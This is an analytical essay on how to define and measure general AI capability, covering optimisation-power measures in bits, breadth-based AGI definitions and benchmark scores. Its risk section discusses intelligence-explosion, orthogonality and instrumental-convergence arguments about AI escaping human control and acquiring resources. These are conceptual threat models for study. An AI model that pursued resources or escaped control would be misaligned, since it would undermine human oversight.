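# Defining General AI Capability: Optimisation Power, Breadth Across Tasks, and Arguments About Risk

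## What general capability means and why the definition matters

General capability is what people mean when they call one artificial intelligence (AI) system more capable than another overall, not just better at chess or translation. Researchers do not agree on how to define or measure it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cites a survey from about twenty years ago that found more than seventy definitions of intelligence in the technical literature. The definition matters because some of the best-known arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous are about what a machine could do with a great deal of intelligence and how quickly it could acquire it. Whether those arguments work depends partly on what "intelligence" means.

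Consider two invented systems. The first, the Specialist, lays out computer chips. Its users give it a list of components and connections, and it finds an arrangement on the silicon that is faster and cheaper than any the best human engineers have produced. It can do nothing else. The second, the Clerk, does a thousand kinds of office work, such as reconciling invoices, booking travel, drafting minutes and answering complaints. It does each about as well as an average office worker, never better. Which of the two is more capable?

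A task is a piece of work with some standard of success. Formal work usually replaces the task with an environment, which responds to each of the agent's actions with an observation and a reward. For the Specialist, an action might be placing one component, and shorter wiring might earn a higher reward. Depth is how well a system does on a given task, compared with people or with other systems. Breadth is the range of different tasks on which a system reaches some stated level. The Specialist has enormous depth but almost no breadth, while the Clerk has a good deal of breadth but only ordinary depth. People disagree about which of the two ranks higher, and their views fall into roughly four camps.

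The first camp defines general intelligence as optimisation power, the ability to bring about outcomes that an agent prefers and that would almost never come about by chance. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) measures this in bits. An agent scores log₂(1/p), where p is the fraction of all possible outcomes that are at least as good, by the agent's own preferences, as the one it achieved. Suppose that one random layout in 2²⁰⁰ is as good as the Specialist's, and that on each office task one random result in 2³⁰ is as good as the Clerk's (I chose these numbers to be different, not realistic).

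The Specialist then scores 200 bits on its one task and the Clerk scores 30 on each of its own, which puts the Specialist well ahead. But bits from independent tasks add up if "as good" means as good on every one of them, so the Clerk's thousand tasks come to 30,000 bits and put it ahead. Yudkowsky reserved the word "intelligence" for "efficient cross-domain optimization", which takes some account of breadth, and did not equate it with raw bits in an arbitrary domain.

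The second camp defines general capability as competence across a wide range of tasks. If competence means performing as well as an average worker, the Clerk ranks far above the Specialist, by a thousand tasks to one. But if it means performing better than any human, the Specialist ranks higher, because it meets that standard on one task and the Clerk meets it on none.

The third camp defines intelligence as efficiency at learning, or how much skill a system gains on new tasks for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. The AI researcher François Chollet proposed this definition in 2019, and the philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, suggests it as one way to quantify intelligence. The description of the two systems is not enough to rank them by this definition, because it covers what they can do but not how much prior knowledge and experience they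 needed. The Clerk could score very low if its makers had to train it on millions of worked examples of every task.

The fourth camp denies that general intelligence is one quantity. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) describes, without adopting, the view that there are many ways to evaluate a thinking system and none has a special claim to the name "intelligence". On this view, the Specialist is better at chips and the Clerk is better at invoices, and there is no further fact about which is more capable.

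### AGI and superintelligence

Most working definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that roughly matches humans across most cognitive tasks, belong to the second camp, but they differ over which tasks count. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's charter compares AI with humans on "economically valuable work", while Google DeepMind uses "most cognitive tasks". The Specialist fails both definitions because, like a pocket calculator, it can do too few kinds of task. The Clerk is harder to classify, because a thousand routine office tasks might cover most of what some people do at a desk but only a modest share of the work that an economy pays for. It could therefore meet one definition and fail the other, even if everyone agreed about what it can do.

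In 2023, a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, people largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) says much of the confusion about whether AGI is near or already here comes from people using different definitions without saying so.

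The next level of capability is superintelligence, an AI system that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains of interest. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) require such a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and to do the work perhaps ten times faster. They exclude AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, because each is superhuman in only one domain.

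They also expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, since current models already are. Real systems have jagged profiles, far above human level on some tasks and below it on others, so a system much like the Clerk, which is average at everything it does, is unlikely to appear. This makes the ranking problem worse, because comparing two jagged profiles requires deciding how much a gain on one task is worth against a loss on another.

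The choice of definition also changes forecasts, sometimes by decades. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compare two answers from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years, even though one might expect the second to follow the first fairly soon. Many forecasters now expect AGI much earlier than either date. Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, looking at the same data and using the same definition, still reach very different conclusions, so definitions explain only part of the disagreement.

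### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The classic argument for runaway machine intelligence comes from the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, including better designers of machines. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. Good concludes that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

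Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, but his argument does not depend on the date.

Good's definition requires a machine to surpass the cleverest human at all intellectual activities, but his argument for an intelligence explosion depends only on its ability to design machines. The argument would apply equally to a machine that surpassed everyone at designing machines but was hopeless at law, poetry and small talk. It would give no reason to expect an explosion from a machine that surpassed everyone at everything except designing machines. Breadth matters to the argument only because it guarantees that the machine surpasses people at machine design.

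In practice, designing a better AI system could take mathematics, programming, some physics, judgement about which experiments to run, and the ability to get colleagues or other machines to run them. If machine design draws on most other intellectual activities, a machine that is superhuman at it must also have broad abilities. In his paragraph, Good lists design as one activity among others and doesn't say whether it draws on most of the rest.

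Neither invented system is ultraintelligent by Good's definition. The Specialist is superhuman at a small part of machine design, and its chips might well make the next Specialist run faster, but it cannot write a better layout program or run a chip factory, so the cycle of improvement stalls without human engineers. The Clerk comes a little closer to the definition because it is broad, but it would contribute less to an intelligence explosion because the average office worker has no experience designing computers.

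### Two claims about risk

The arguments about danger that use these definitions depend on two claims. The first is that some capability, at a high enough level, makes an AI system dangerous. The second is that this capability could arrive quickly, leaving people little time to notice and respond.

Two theses usually support the claim about danger. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A brilliant machine could, in principle, care only about counting grains of sand, so nobody can rely on intelligence alone to make a machine benevolent. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means, such as acquiring resources. More computers and money would be useful both to a machine that wanted to count sand and to one that wanted to cure malaria. In *Existential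 risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) reconstruct the standard argument from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They conclude that the word "intelligence" means something different in each premise.

The claim about speed concerns takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A fast takeoff takes months or less. (Thorstad reports that on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's stricter scale, a fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, and one of months or years is moderate.) The usual mechanism is recursive improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. Thorstad, who doubts that any of this will happen, asks anyone who predicts it to specify three things: a quantity,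 a reason to think its growth will accelerate, and a reason to think the growth will last long enough to mark a break in human history. On the most natural reading, Good's quantity is general intelligence, a single trait that people and machines can both have more or less of.

So each claim needs a quantity that has the property claimed for it. The quantity that makes a system dangerous has to let it do serious harm, and the quantity that takes off has to contribute to its own growth. Good treats these as the same quantity by calling both intelligence, which could be right but isn't guaranteed.

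Chalmers restates the argument for an intelligence explosion without using the word "intelligence". Let G be a self-amplifying capacity, meaning that systems with more G are at least proportionately better at creating systems with still more G. Let H be a capacity that people care about, for good or ill, such as the capacity to do science, create weapons or take over the world. If people can create systems with more G than they have, and if large enough increases in G always bring some increase in H, then both G and H will explode unless something prevents it. Chalmers gives programming ability as an example of G and a specific reasoning ability as an example of H.

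The restatement is an improvement, I think, mostly because it exposes the link between G and H, which the original hides.

 

That link needs its own evidence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which is a large part of why "intelligence" seems to name a single thing. But Chalmers warns that a correlation found in humans may not hold in artificial systems. For example, a machine's programming ability could double every few months while its ability to persuade people stayed the same.

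Chalmers has two replies to this worry. First, the correlation only has to hold for some type of system that people or machines can go on building, not for every possible system. Second, a system with more G does not need more H itself, as long as it is better at *creating* systems that have H. A superhuman designer of AI systems with no talent for strategy, and no interest in anything beyond its next design, could still produce a successor with strategic talent and wider interests.

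## Intelligence as optimisation power

Good's argument requires a single quantity that people and machines can both have more or less of, and the first camp proposes one with a formula. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted to measure how strongly a person, a program, natural selection or anything else pushes the world towards the outcomes it prefers. His score in bits is log₂(1/p), where p is the fraction of possible outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. If the outcomes are few and equally likely, counting them gives p.

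Suppose there are eight possible outcomes and the agent gets its second favourite. Two of the eight, that outcome and the favourite, are at least as good as the one it got, so p is 1/4 and the score is 2 bits. The favourite would have scored 3 bits. The worst outcome scores 0, because every outcome is at least as good as it. Each extra bit halves p. If only one random draw in a million would be at least as good as the agent's outcome, the score is about 19.9 bits.

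In *Optimization*, a post from earlier in 2008, Yudkowsky applies the idea to a Toyota Corolla. A Corolla contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms, and almost none of the ways to arrange them would produce a vehicle. The car isn't optimal, since faster and safer cars exist, but its designers still had to find an arrangement in the tiny fraction that work as a car.

The score also measures how improbable an outcome would be if nothing were optimising for it, so Yudkowsky treats a high score as evidence of an optimiser. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that an improbable outcome can also be evidence against one. Suppose you know that any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, and you see a 10-bit outcome. Chance alone would do that well only once in 1,024 tries, but an optimiser would have done far better, so the outcome is evidence that no optimiser was present.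 The objection is correct, but it matters more when the score is used to detect optimisers than when it is used to measure one that is known to be there.

Detecting an optimiser is also difficult because any outcome can look like successful optimisation if you choose the agent's preferences afterwards. Thirty coin flips produce some string of heads and tails, and a mind that wanted exactly that string would have scored 30 bits. Yudkowsky's safeguard is to compare the lengths of two descriptions. Positing an optimiser is worthwhile only if describing a mind's goals and power, and then what happened given those, takes less space in total than describing what happened directly. If a coin always lands heads, saying that it wants to land heads doesn't shorten the description.

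### Efficient and cross-domain

Measuring optimisation power in bits leaves out the time and resources used. A commenter on *Optimization* observed that if you ignore these, the best algorithm is usually exhaustive search, which tries every possibility and keeps the best. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) give the example of two agents that can shape the world to their preferences equally well, although one needs much more computation and time. The two have the same optimisation power, but the one that needs less seems more intelligent. Muehlhauser and Salamon therefore follow Yudkowsky in measuring intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used.

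Yudkowsky most wanted his measure of intelligence to judge evolution correctly. Natural selection has made butterflies, which no engineer can make, and it looks brilliant when measured only in bits of optimisation. But it took billions of years and the lives and deaths of an entire planet's organisms. Human engineers use far fewer resources and are catching up quickly, so evolution is stupid by human standards once resources are counted.

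The phrase "cross-domain" distinguishes intelligence from narrow optimisation, such as that of a chess program, which can steer a chessboard with enormous power but do nothing else. Yudkowsky points out that in real life, taking the opponent's queen off the board by hand is a creative move rather than an illegal one, and a definition of intelligence should give credit for it. He therefore defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimisation", which means getting preferred results with few resources, by routes that can run through any part of the world. However, the formula has no term for breadth. It gives a number for one ranking over one space of outcomes, so the reader has to judge how many domains an agent can work in and how different they are.

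### The case for the account

The definition's main advantage, at least for thinking about machines, is that it doesn't refer to humans. Yudkowsky compares using IQ tests for AI to the Wright brothers trying to design an aeroplane with a "Fly-Q" test standardised on the average pigeon. Measuring AI against humans also distorts judgements of its progress. People don't notice the effort in solutions that are obvious to them, so a program that can't find those solutions seems to them to have no intelligence, even when it does far better than chance.

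Because the definition refers only to results, it covers processes whose internal workings have nothing in common. Natural selection qualifies despite having no mind, as long as its "preferences" don't run in circles. They sometimes do, as when one gene variant beats a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. Yudkowsky says a system going round that loop isn't optimising anything. You can also recognise optimisation without knowing its purpose. If explorers found alien machinery wired with flexible superconducting cables, they could tell that something had solved the problem of moving electricity extremely well, even if they had no idea what the electricity was for.

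The definition also explains why someone who knows a powerful optimiser's goal can predict the outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. Someone playing against Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, can't predict its moves but can be fairly sure that it will win. By contrast, predicting where the balls will stop after a billiards shot normally requires working through the collisions along the way. People worried about machines cleverer than humans can still predict outcomes if they know the machines' goals.

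A more recent version still focuses on results but does not measure them in bits. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), compares intelligence to an engine. Rocket engines and hamster muscles work differently, but both turn other forms of energy into motion. Similarly, intelligence is whatever predicts and steers. A stock market predicts in one narrow domain, and the chess program Stockfish steers in another.

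Prediction has a fairly objective scale. If you score a forecaster by the probability it gave to the true outcome, it does best by exaggerating. When something is 80% likely, claiming certainty scores 0.8 on average, while reporting 80% scores only 0.68. If you score by the *logarithm* of the probability instead, the honest forecast does best. The logarithm also gives the same total whether you treat the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground as one question or two. Good predictors therefore tend to agree, but good steerers need not, because steering has a free parameter, the destination. For example, a pineapple pizza is a failure of steering for Alice, who hates pineapple, and a success for Bob, who loves it.

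### Agents that can pursue any goal

That free parameter suggests another way to define generality, by whether an agent can accept any goal. *Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI* (2023) calls an AI goal-complete if it takes an arbitrary goal as input and outputs actions that effectively steer the future towards it. The analogy is with the universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program that any other such machine can run. Early video games such as Breakout had circuits built for one game, but now even an electric toothbrush may contain a chip that could run almost any program. The post predicts that AI will change in the same way, with one general system for pursuing goals replacing many special-purpose ones.

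A commenter objected that no such agent can exist, citing a "no free lunch" theorem which says that no search method beats blind guessing when averaged over every possible way of assigning values to outcomes. Most possible goals specify a position for every atom in the universe, and a person trying hard would do no better at them than someone acting at random. The reply was that the same objection applies to Turing machines, since most of them print absurdly long random-looking strings that no real computer could produce, yet nobody thinks this makes the idea of a universal computer useless.

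The commenter then asked a harder question, which was whether a machine is goal-complete if it acts at random until it happens to reach its goal. Such a machine accepts any goal and, given long enough, achieves it. The response was that the machine doesn't steer *effectively*, and that humans count as general because many of them can do much better than chance on a very broad range of goals.

This seems like the right response, but it gives up most of what made the definition attractive. "Any goal" has become "a broad range of goals, pursued with a fair amount of optimisation power", and someone has to specify how broad the range is and which goals it includes. The Specialist clearly fails, because it accepts only requests for chip layouts. Whether the Clerk passes depends on what happens when its users ask for a thousand-and-first kind of work, which its description doesn't cover. By the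 end of the exchange, the post's defender thought the disagreement was about whether Yudkowsky's notion of optimisation power is coherent enough to rely on.

### How many outcomes are there?

The agent that got the second best of eight outcomes, and scored 2 bits, would score higher if the six worse outcomes were divided more finely. If one of them was "spends the night at the airport", someone could divide it into ten outcomes, one for each gate the agent might sleep beside. Dividing the other five just as finely would make sixty worse outcomes and 62 altogether. Two in 62 is one in 31, so the agent's score would rise from 2 bits to about 4.95, even though its behaviour and its result were the same.

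*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the count of outcomes with a default probability distribution, which gives the chance of each outcome if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. A score of 2 bits means the default chance of doing this well was one in four. Splitting a night at the airport into ten outcomes, one for each gate, also splits its probability among them, so the score doesn't change. The definition works for continuous outcomes too, which can't be counted. This refines Yudkowsky's definition more than it departs from it, since he had already allowed for a prior measure describing the unoptimised probabilities.

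The score still depends on an arbitrary choice of default. The Specialist scores 200 bits if the default is components scattered at random. If the default is a human engineer's layout, and human engineers would match the Specialist's layout once in a million attempts, it scores about 20. The second figure is probably closer to what a customer wants to know, but it reintroduces the comparison with humans that the definition was supposed to avoid.

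One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines two adjacent buttons. One brings about the best possible world by your preferences, and the other gives you a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, but their scores are vastly different. Getting a taco is also easier in Berkeley than in a desert, so a sensible default has to reflect how easy things are in each place. The commenter concludes that finding the right default is basically the entire problem, because it requires already knowing what makes some tasks harder than others.

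### Rare outcomes that are easy to reach

A commenter named Toby made a related point to Yudkowsky using two tasks. In the first, a program must output ten million identical bits. In the second, it must output ten million bits that play as a pleasant song when treated as an MP3 file. Only two strings satisfy the first task, all 0s and all 1s, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. Vastly more strings make a pleasant song, so success at the second task scores lower, even though it is much harder than the first, which takes only a few lines of code.

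Yudkowsky replied that the first task only looks easy because people see the pattern at once, and so invent the short program without noticing. For a mind that could only guess and be told "right" or "wrong", the first task would be harder. He thought that what people call impressive is a more complicated notion, which one should build from optimisation power and facts about how humans search. Another commenter answered that minds usually get more feedback than a yes or no, and that the first task is easy again if each attempt is graded by how close it came.

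A more technical version of the same problem appears in the comments on *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), a post by the researcher Stuart Armstrong. Subtracting one number from another is easy, but no known method is fast in every case of the satisfiability problem, which is to find values that make a complicated logical formula true. If the two tasks are set up so that a random guess has the same chance of being right, a pocket calculator scores as many bits of optimisation power as a machine that could solve hard satisfiability problems.

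Yudkowsky's reply defends the number as a description of outcomes but not as a measure of ability, because two systems with equal scores can differ enormously in what they could do next. He accepts something close to this in the case of Deep Blue. Its programmers solved the problem once, by writing the program, whereas the program has to work out its moves in every game separately and adds more bits to its total each time. The Clerk's 30,000 bits for a thousand office tasks could likewise come from a thousand separate skills or from one short program that covers them all.

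### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson, an economist, replied to *Measuring Optimization Power* that it was unclear what distinguished intelligence, defined this way, from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely things. For example, a billionaire who wants a house on a particular cliff can usually get one. Another commenter suggested that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, as when you buy a phone instead of designing it. That is often true, but it supports Hanson's point, because the bits of optimisation measured in the buyer's life then include the results of other people's thinking.

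A commenter on *Optimization* had made much the same point about circumstances. With a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, the commenter might manage to build a motor vehicle, but on a desert island perhaps only a litter or a wooden bicycle. Yudkowsky replied that this is why he speaks of optimisation *processes*. Building a nuclear power station takes an economy and a history of science, so the score applies to the whole process, not to any one engineer. The reply is consistent, but it makes the measure awkward for ranking individual AI systems, which also differ in the tools, data and hardware people give them.

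Dividing optimisation power by resources is supposed to account for the large amount of money the billionaire used. Hanson thought that simply dividing made little sense. He wanted a production function, which economists use to describe how a system's output on a task depends on each of its inputs and features. With one, you could work out how much the output would rise if you slightly increased one input and held the rest fixed.

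He was right about the division, as blind guessing shows. The best of N random tries usually falls around the top 1/N of outcomes, which amounts to about log₂ N bits. A thousand tries therefore give about 10 bits, or 0.01 bits per try, while a million tries give about 20 bits, or 0.00002 bits per try. The method is the same in both cases, but dividing bits by tries makes it appear 500 times less intelligent in the longer run.

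In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky concedes that the division is "very naive" and gives an example in which one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion computing operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion. Their quotients are identical, but he thinks the second mind is probably the better designed. It could be far better, because if testing one random guess took a single operation, blind guessing would reach about 40 bits with a trillion operations and only about 41 with two trillion.

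Yudkowsky doesn't accept that a production function solves the problem. A rate of return is also one quantity divided by another. Economists can compare unlike inputs because markets put prices on them, but somebody has to work out what those prices should be, and in his words "a society with stupid hedge funds ends up with stupid valuations". You also can't use an economy's prices to measure how clever that economy is, because a cleverer one might set different prices. If a mind would give up two units of processing power for one unit of memory, an observer would have to assume part of the answer to tell whether memory is worth twice as much or the mind is bad at using its processors.

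Yudkowsky falls back on a partial ordering, in which one system ranks above another if it gets better results from the same resources, and some pairs can't be ranked. This gives up the single number that made the original measure attractive. The ordering still puts human engineers above natural selection because, he says, engineers with 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments would produce far better designs than biology has. But it can't rank the Specialist against the Clerk, since each beats the other at its own work however much computing power you give them both.

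Hanson's alternative has a gap too, because you can't tell from a list of inputs and features which of them is the intelligence. But it fits questions about growth much better than a single score does, and Yudkowsky later made "returns on cognitive reinvestment" the key issue in Good's thesis in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

### Armstrong's objections and later measures

In *How to measure optimisation power*, Armstrong objected that it was unclear exactly what "a million random tries" meant. A default distribution solves that problem, provided you can find one. His more fundamental objection was that bits measure how hard a solution would be to find by chance, not how good it is. An AI might find a plan ten thousand bits rarer than the best human plan but only slightly better, and Armstrong saw no reason to fear such an AI. He suggested instead measuring how far a system moves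 the world from the status quo.

Some commenters thought the measure was working properly here. Suppose you want to maximise your chance of success, and half of all plans already give you at least a 99% chance. One bit gets you one of those plans, and a hundred more bits can add at most another percentage point. These commenters blamed the problem for leaving little room for improvement. Their reply is reasonable, but it concedes Armstrong's point that you can't infer the size of an effect from the number of bits behind it unless you also know how much better the rare outcomes are.

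A ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another, and this is a bigger problem when actions have uncertain results. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* scores an action by averaging the bits of its possible outcomes. Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes, and the best is worth 100 to the agent, the third best 95 and the worst nothing. An action that is certain to produce the third best scores log₂(8/3), or about 1.42 bits. A coin flip between the best and the worst scores 1.5 bits, the average of 3 and 0. The gamble scores higher, although it is worth 50 on average and the safe action is worth 95.

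The obvious fix is to use utilities, numbers that express how much better one outcome is than another. But the zero point and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, so a good measure shouldn't change if every utility is increased by the same constant or multiplied by ten. To meet that condition, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries subtracting the worst outcome's utility from every utility. It then calculates what fraction of the default expected utility, measured this way, comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, and converts that fraction to bits as before.

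The new measure passes the test of scale but doesn't do what its inventors wanted. They meant it to give more credit for reaching the second best of three outcomes when that outcome is nearly as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst. It gives 0 bits in both cases. The worst outcome contributes no utility above the minimum, so the top two always account for all of it, and a fraction of 1 is worth 0 bits.

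The post rejects the measure for a different reason, which is that it is sensitive to a made-up worst outcome with no chance of happening. The flaw is real, but the post is wrong to say that such an outcome can push the score arbitrarily low. If eight equally likely outcomes have utilities from 0 to 7, the best supplies 7 of the total of 28, or a quarter, and so scores 2 bits. Adding an impossible outcome with a utility of minus a million makes each of the eight real outcomes worth about a million more than the minimum. The best then supplies almost exactly an eighth of the total, and its score rises to almost 3 bits. Yudkowsky's original measure gives 3 bits, so a bad enough impossible outcome undoes the repair.

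John Wentworth's proposal, which the same post reviews, handles both uncertain outcomes and differences in value. It turns the agent's utilities into a target probability distribution, in which each extra unit of utility doubles an outcome's probability. Maximising expected utility is then equivalent to minimising the expected number of bits needed to describe the world in a code designed for that target. An action that is better by three units of expected utility shortens the description by three bits on average. But if every utility is multiplied by ten, which doesn't change what the agent wants or does, the same action shortens it by thirty bits.

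You could remove that dependence on the utility scale by choosing two reference outcomes and expressing every gain in expected utility as a fraction of the difference between them. The result would also reflect how good the outcomes are. However, it would be ordinary expected utility in different units, not a measure in bits, and someone would have to choose the two reference outcomes.

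## General capability as breadth across tasks

To measure breadth, you list tasks, set a pass mark for each and count the passes. Measuring optimisation power requires a space of outcomes, a default distribution over them and a ranking of those outcomes by the agent's preferences.

People have used "artificial general intelligence" in roughly this sense from the start. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997 for systems that could work in almost any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. The AI researcher Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001, and it became the title of a book by Ben Goertzel.

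Breadth is easy to test, because anyone can check whether a system can proofread a contract by giving it one. It also fits the ordinary meaning of "general". People don't call the Go program AlphaGo general, even though its victories would have been very improbable by chance. Testing for breadth also requires no theory of goals, because each task has its own standard of success, so someone can check the Clerk's invoices without knowing whether the Clerk wants anything.

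Because a breadth score leaves out goals, it gives no information about how a system will behave when it has a choice. Burnell and colleagues treat a system's propensities, such as its willingness to take risks, as something to measure separately.

### Paid work or mental abilities

Economic definitions take their list of tasks from the labour market. OpenAI's charter, quoted in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Highly autonomous" rules out a tool that needs a person at every step, and "most" allows for some jobs the system can't do. Sarma and colleagues use a definition that is slightly easier to meet, because the system only has to match humans.

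The expert surveys use more demanding definitions. "High-level machine intelligence" means machines that outperform humans at every task. "Full automation of labour" also requires employers to deploy the machines, which helps to explain the 69-year gap between the two forecasts. A machine might be able to do every job in a hospital long before the hospital could afford it, license it or persuade patients to accept it. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median forecast date moved 13 years earlier for high-level machine intelligence and 48 years earlier for full automation. Even when the definition stays the same, how the question is framed can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

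A list of economically valuable tasks has the advantage that no AI researcher wrote it, but the weight of each task changes with prices. If machines take over translation and the price of a translated page falls to almost nothing, translation makes up a smaller share of economically valuable work, so the machines' success at it counts for less. Profit is an even worse measure of capability. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. They object that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent.

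Cognitive definitions take their tasks from the study of the human mind and usually leave out physical work. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* argues that a definition without locomotion isn't really general. A system could meet a cognitive definition but not one based on paid work, or the reverse. For example, a system with no body could pass every mental test and still be unable to do most of what plumbers, nurses and farm workers do for a living. A system that forgot every conversation overnight would fail on memory, but it could still do most paid work if its employers found ways to work around this.

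### The Levels of AGI grid

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, proposed a grid called the Levels of AGI that rates depth and breadth separately. The rows are levels of performance, starting at Level 0, which is no AI. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled human. A "Competent" one reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The two columns separate narrow systems, which handle a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, from general ones, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

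AlphaGo is at the Virtuoso level in the narrow column. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" to mean a system at the Competent level in the general column.

The Specialist, which does one thing, goes in the narrow column as Superhuman. The Clerk is harder to place, but it probably belongs in the narrow column too, because a thousand office tasks are still a clearly scoped set and it isn't described as able to learn others.

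Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) argue in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that generality comes in degrees, and that a yes-or-no answer is too crude for forecasting an AI agent's effects on the world. They propose five levels of generality, above a zero for systems that can't perform a task in any domain, and rate four systems on this scale.

| Level | What the agent can do | Systems rated |
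|---|---|---|
| G.1 | One specific task, with no transfer even to closely related ones | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A set of closely related tasks, such as board games | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Several domains that call on different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | The majority of human cognitive domains | None |
| G.5 | Every human cognitive task in every domain | None |

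On this scale the Specialist is at G.1, and the Clerk, which handles both words and numbers, is plausibly at G.3. The criticism is right about the grid, but less so about the definition behind it. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance, and a range can be wider or narrower. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) makes a smaller change to the grid by adding a middle column, "Broad", for diverse tasks across several domains.

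Unlike the grid, the five levels don't specify a pass mark. An agent at G.4 operates "successfully" across most domains, but a legal memo that counts as successful for a trainee would be a failure for a senior partner. The same system could be at G.4 when judged against an unskilled adult and at G.1 when judged against the best expert alive. Breadth is therefore closer to a curve than a single number, with a separate count of tasks for each standard.

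### A score from human ability tests

Hendrycks and colleagues require an AGI to have at least the range of mental abilities that a well-educated adult has, and to be at least as good at them. They base their list of tasks on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, the most thoroughly tested account of how human mental abilities fit together. The model comes from more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. It has three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Almost all major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals now follow this model.

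Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the model into ten components, each worth a tenth of the total score. An examiner works through the tasks by hand. Some are academic, such as describing the end of the Cold War, and others would be easy for most people, such as recalling an address the user mentioned earlier in the day. A system that can do everything on the list scores 100% and counts as AGI.

| Component (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
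|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

An earlier version of the paper gave GPT-5 a score of 58%. Both models are now old, but newer scores are hard to find. Hendrycks and colleagues' website gives results only for these two, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still relies on the 2025 figures. The table is best read as an illustration of the method, since it doesn't show how general today's AI systems are.

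The scores from Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate uneven capability well because they show where a model is strong or weak. GPT-5 received full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this memory deficit to amnesia, since a user has to explain the context again in every session.

The weights look odder at the level of individual abilities, where planning is worth one point in a hundred, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately. Hendrycks and colleagues say they weighted the ten components equally to prioritise breadth, and that other weightings could be reasonable.

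### How the averaging rule decides the result

Suppose a system scores 90% on nine components and 0% on the tenth. The arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, of its scores is 81%. The geometric mean is 0%, because it is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, and a single zero makes that product zero. Depending on which mean you use, you could truthfully report the same results as four-fifths of the way to AGI or as no progress.

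The choice between the rules depends on whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Adding up points assumes that it can. Hendrycks and colleagues add up points, but they also compare intelligence to an engine limited by its weakest parts, which is a reason to use a different rule. They concede that the total could be misleading and recommend publishing the whole profile with it.

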